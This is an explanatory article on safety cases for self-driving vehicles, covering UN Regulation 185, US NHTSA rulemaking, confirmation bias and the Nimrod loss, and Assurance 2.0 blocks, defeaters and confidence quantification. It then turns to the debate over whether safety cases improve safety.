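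The acceptance criterion is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, raised concerns about this requirement and argued that regulators should set requirements that people can assess and verify. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may compare their system with a model driver, data on real drivers or defined behaviour, and must explain how they applied the concept. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same criterion by different standards, and much depends on how critically the authorities read the explanation. Governments may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

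Monitoring under the UN's requirements could catch problems like the one with school buses if manufacturers track more than crashes. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Researchers tested two simple leading indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one recording showed a crash and another showed normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision about 83%. Neither would detect a car that breaks the rule on passing school buses while keeping a safe distance from everything around it, so that rule needs its own indicator.

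Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote. Work on a second phase has begun, and Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

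### Where US rulemaking stands

The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

US federal rules do not yet set performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA began work on them on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). US vehicle standards must be objective, with tests that let a manufacturer establish for itself whether a vehicle complies. Whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement, which does not fit that form easily, so the eventual standard may be quite different from the UN rules. Most of NHTSA's other current proposals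 adapt old standards to vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, for example by removing the requirement for windscreen wipers.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and work zones among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

Federal oversight currently relies heavily on what happens after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and December 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up under the current reporting order, which also covers driver assistance, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. Crash reporting can reveal a defect once it has contributed to a crash. To find one earlier, NHTSA depends on complaints, videos and violation counts from school districts.

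## Judging how much confidence the argument deserves

An assessor who has read the evidence for all five premises still has to decide how strongly to believe the conclusion. This requires distinguishing between whether a claim is true, how strongly the evidence supports it, and how confident the assessor feels.

Suppose a developer claims that a car's pedestrian detector meets its requirement at night, and the detector has passed a test. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a bad detector would pass the same test. If good detectors pass 95% of the time and bad ones 90%, an assessor who was 90% confident before the test should still be about 90% confident after it, and almost none of that confidence comes from the test. If bad detectors pass only 5% of the time, the same result would raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to 95%.

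*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends weighing evidence this way. One of its measures, the logarithm of the ratio between the two pass rates, goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking in the Second World War. The measure also explains why a hundredth successful test adds little. That result is already expected, so the developer would do better to look for a different kind of evidence.

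### How a well-drawn argument can mislead

Rushby separates the question of how much acknowledged doubts should weaken a safety case's conclusion from the problem that people judge doubts badly, mainly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information so that it fits their existing beliefs. People who write safety cases are especially exposed to this bias because their job is to show that the system is safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep the bias out.

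Missing evidence can mislead even a careful author. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of US bombers in the Second World War, which returned with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour, but the statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count covered only aircraft that had survived, and that most aircraft hit in the engines had not come back. A developer who collects examples of night-time pedestrians from a car's own detection log makes the same mistake, because the log leaves out every pedestrian the car failed to detect.

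The Nimrod Review (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known account of a safety case that failed. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 that should have exposed this danger. The company rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning one or two in the life of the fleet, although fault records showed about 40 a year. It left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but told its customer that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

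Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases".

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. It limits a safety case to a few kinds of argument step, which they call blocks. The table applies the original five blocks to an invented case for the claim "the system detects pedestrians well enough at night".

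| Block | What it does | In the night-time case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Well enough" becomes "at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path, before they are 40 metres away" |
| Calculation | Derives one value from others | The car's speed, response time and brakes let it stop within 40 metres |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One claim for lit roads and one for unlit roads |
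| Substitution | Replaces a claim with another that justifies it | "The detector had no late detections in 3,000 varied encounters" stands in for "it is late for fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians" |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what someone measured | The test log records 3,000 encounters and no late detections |

The last two rows separate what the developer measured from what they want to conclude. Wald's insight depended on this distinction, because the Air Force had measured damage but wanted to know about survival. A sixth block, added later, lets the author argue for a claim by refuting its opposite.

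In 2015 Rushby accepted that some steps in a safety case would always be inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, asked safety case writers to make every step deductive where they could, and by 2024 they had concluded that an inductive step either contains a fallacy or lacks a subclaim. The missing piece often goes into a side claim, which states the conditions under which a step holds. If an argument splits night driving into lit and unlit roads, the side claim might be that a detector that works on both kinds of road works everywhere in the operating domain at night. That claim looks doubtful once it is written out, because it doesn't account for rain or the glare of oncoming headlights.

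Side claims make doubts easier to find but don't remove them. If an author splits a claim by hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that someone diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. A diligent analysis can still miss hazards, so the completeness objection to lists of hazardous scenarios applies here too.

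The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one whose authors have examined every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if somebody has identified them and judged that they don't matter. The authors therefore have to look for doubts, or "defeaters", as systematically as engineers look for hazards.

### Three doubts about the night-time claim

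A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls these rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, respectively. The night-time claim could face all three kinds.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | What happens if it stands |
|---|---|---|
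| Rebutting: the detector misses people in dark clothes on unlit roads | Separate results for enough such people on such roads | The developer adds a thermal camera, say, or restricts the car to lit roads at night |
| Undermining: the testers took the 3,000 encounters from the car's own detection log | A new count that uses an independent record, such as people walking set routes | The developer discards the results and repeats the test, though the detector may be fine |
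| Undercutting: the testers used the previous version of the software | The same encounters, replayed through the new version | The new version has no night-time evidence, so the old one stays in service |

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater that is upheld or still unanswered makes the claim it challenges "unsupported", not "false". For example, the testers' use of old software doesn't show that the new version fails to detect anyone. But every claim that rests on an unsupported claim also becomes unsupported, up to the claim that the car is safe enough to deploy. A developer who thinks a defeater is a false alarm has to attach an argument against it, and the defeater and the argument can both stay on record for the next assessor who has the same doubt.

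Bloomfield and Rushby allow a developer to accept a defeater as a residual doubt if the risk from its worst plausible consequences is small enough. A doubt about people in dark clothes on unlit roads would not qualify, because such people are common and one could be killed. Small doubts also add up, so ten of one kind may be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

A developer can abuse this method by listing only defeaters that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes keeping a written record of why each defeater was raised or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement and the defeater's potential impact. A reviewer could then check the developer's reasons for deciding, for example, that dark clothing was not a problem.

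### Applying the method to a self-driving vehicle

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (October 2025), which has a co-author at Wayve, divides an Assurance 2.0 case according to the development process in an attempt to make it complete. It defines 15 stages, such as test planning, and examines the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation behind each one. Another set of claims covers how the quality of each of these was measured. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, so the paper includes spreadsheets to hold them.

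The case study fills in three of the 15 spreadsheets for Wayve's system. The first lists requirements documents and their reviews. The second lists the CVs of test staff, with checks that each person is suitably qualified and experienced. The third lists written procedures for monitoring and updating the vehicles, with audits against two standards. The case study therefore tested whether the template can organise a company's documents. It contains no driving results, and its spreadsheets have no column for defeaters, although they are Assurance 2.0's main addition.

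A test manager's CV matters, since an unqualified manager is a good reason to doubt a test. But a developer could complete all 150 cases without finding out whether the car detects a pedestrian in dark clothes. A large set of approved documents is no guarantee of safety either, since the Nimrod had one. The authors acknowledge that their qualitative measures are not enough for complex evidence and plan to develop quantitative ones.

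### Putting a number on confidence

People disagree about whether an assessor should express confidence in a whole argument as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, argue that words can hide disagreement, as when officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Numbers also help a developer decide where more evidence is worth its cost and relax requirements sensibly for less critical parts.

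Doubt about an argument also affects the estimated risk. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in an argument that the chance of a fatal failure is one in a million per journey, and thinks the chance could be one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the 1% doubt. This confidence is a judgement about the argument, unlike the statistical confidence a developer gets from miles driven.

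Graydon and Holloway's 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways to calculate confidence in an argument as a number. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results. They also objected that the inventors seldom tested their methods by experiment or against history, and usually offered one example in which the answer looked reasonable. They followed the report with a journal paper in 2017.

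In one of those examples, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. The table shows how confidence in the list affects confidence that the system is safe, first under the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised and then under the one Bloomfield and Rushby published in December 2025.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Criticised method | Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
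|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

Under the criticised method, an assessor who was almost sure the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side claim and multiply by the confidence in it, so the resulting confidence in the system is very low, as it should be.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their two earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, and the other added up the doubts. Both ignore what the subclaims are about, so 20 subclaims at 95% each always give 36% with the first formula and zero with the second. The new method depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts, so 95% confidence from testing and 90% from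 code analysis combine to 99.5%. If the subclaims cover separate situations, the result is an average weighted by risk.

An average can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose unlit roads carry 5% of the night-time risk, and the assessor is 50% confident about them and 95% confident about everything else. The average is 93%, even though the car may be unable to detect people in the dark. Graydon and Holloway made the same objection to other methods, using an example with 19 strong subclaims and one weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their calculation comes last, after assessors have resolved the defeaters and judged every subclaim true, so an assessor would already have rejected the claim about unlit roads. The reply works, but it relies on the assessor's judgement, rather than the calculation, to catch the problem.

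Graydon and Holloway also showed that results can depend on how an author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. Their weights are a stronger reply to it, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight.

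The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement, and in 2024 they wrote that the absolute values from their calculations have little significance. A developer can reasonably use these numbers to compare two versions of an argument or to find its weakest part, but nobody has shown that a total of, say, 95% means a car is ready for the road.

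### What the assessor personally understands

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, is concerned that the people who approve a system may not understand its safety case. Software can now generate large parts of a safety case, and a fluent, consistent document gives readers the impression that they understand it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step.

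Bloomfield proposes two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, argues that the people involved understand the system well enough for a particular decision. The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each assessor or decision-maker describes their own understanding of how the system behaves, what the evidence shows, and which doubts remain. The statement extends the summary judgement that assessors already write in Assurance 2.0.

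For the night-time claim, a decision-maker might have to explain which pedestrians the car is most likely to fail to detect, why the developer believes such pedestrians are rare, and what result would change the decision to deploy. QinetiQ's staff could not have answered such questions about the Nimrod because they had not read the reports.

These statements could also become a formality, particularly if software drafts them, so Bloomfield's suggestions for testing reviewers are more promising than the statements themselves. An organisation could give reviewers a plausible argument with a deliberate flaw, ask them to retell a formal argument as a story, or make them defend it without automated help. He describes the work as preliminary and has not yet run trials.

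### Whether safety cases make systems safer

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, are "little more than detailed anecdotes". The criticism is notable because all three work at York, and Hawkins co-wrote SACE.

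They also explain that better evidence is scarce because companies rarely publish their safety cases, no company will pay to assure the same system twice, and serious accidents are too rare to compare easily. Most other safety activities have the same problem. For this reason, they would ask whether and when safety cases work better than the alternatives, instead of whether safety cases work at all.

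The main alternative to a safety case is a detailed standard for developers to follow, an approach with a good record in aviation. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although some had come from faulty requirements. Developers of that software follow DO-178C, a guideline with 71 objectives for the most critical programs. But Rushby points out that such a record is weaker evidence about new kinds of system. A driverless car has no equivalent guideline with decades of experience behind it, so its developer needs a safety case to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

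Habli and colleagues outline a study that could test this reasoning. It would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues consider it plausible that a clearer argument would make little difference to familiar wheel-braking software but would prevent incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself.

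More recent research has not settled the question. The surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby discussed in December 2025 recorded opinions on ways to evaluate safety cases, and few participants were enthusiastic about using numbers. These opinions can't show whether the systems became safer. Habli and colleagues consider case studies inside companies more practical than experiments. A researcher could follow one developer's safety case and record each time it led engineers to change the design, restrict the operating domain or delay a release. If it never did, that would be a reason to doubt its value long before there were enough accidents to analyze statistically.
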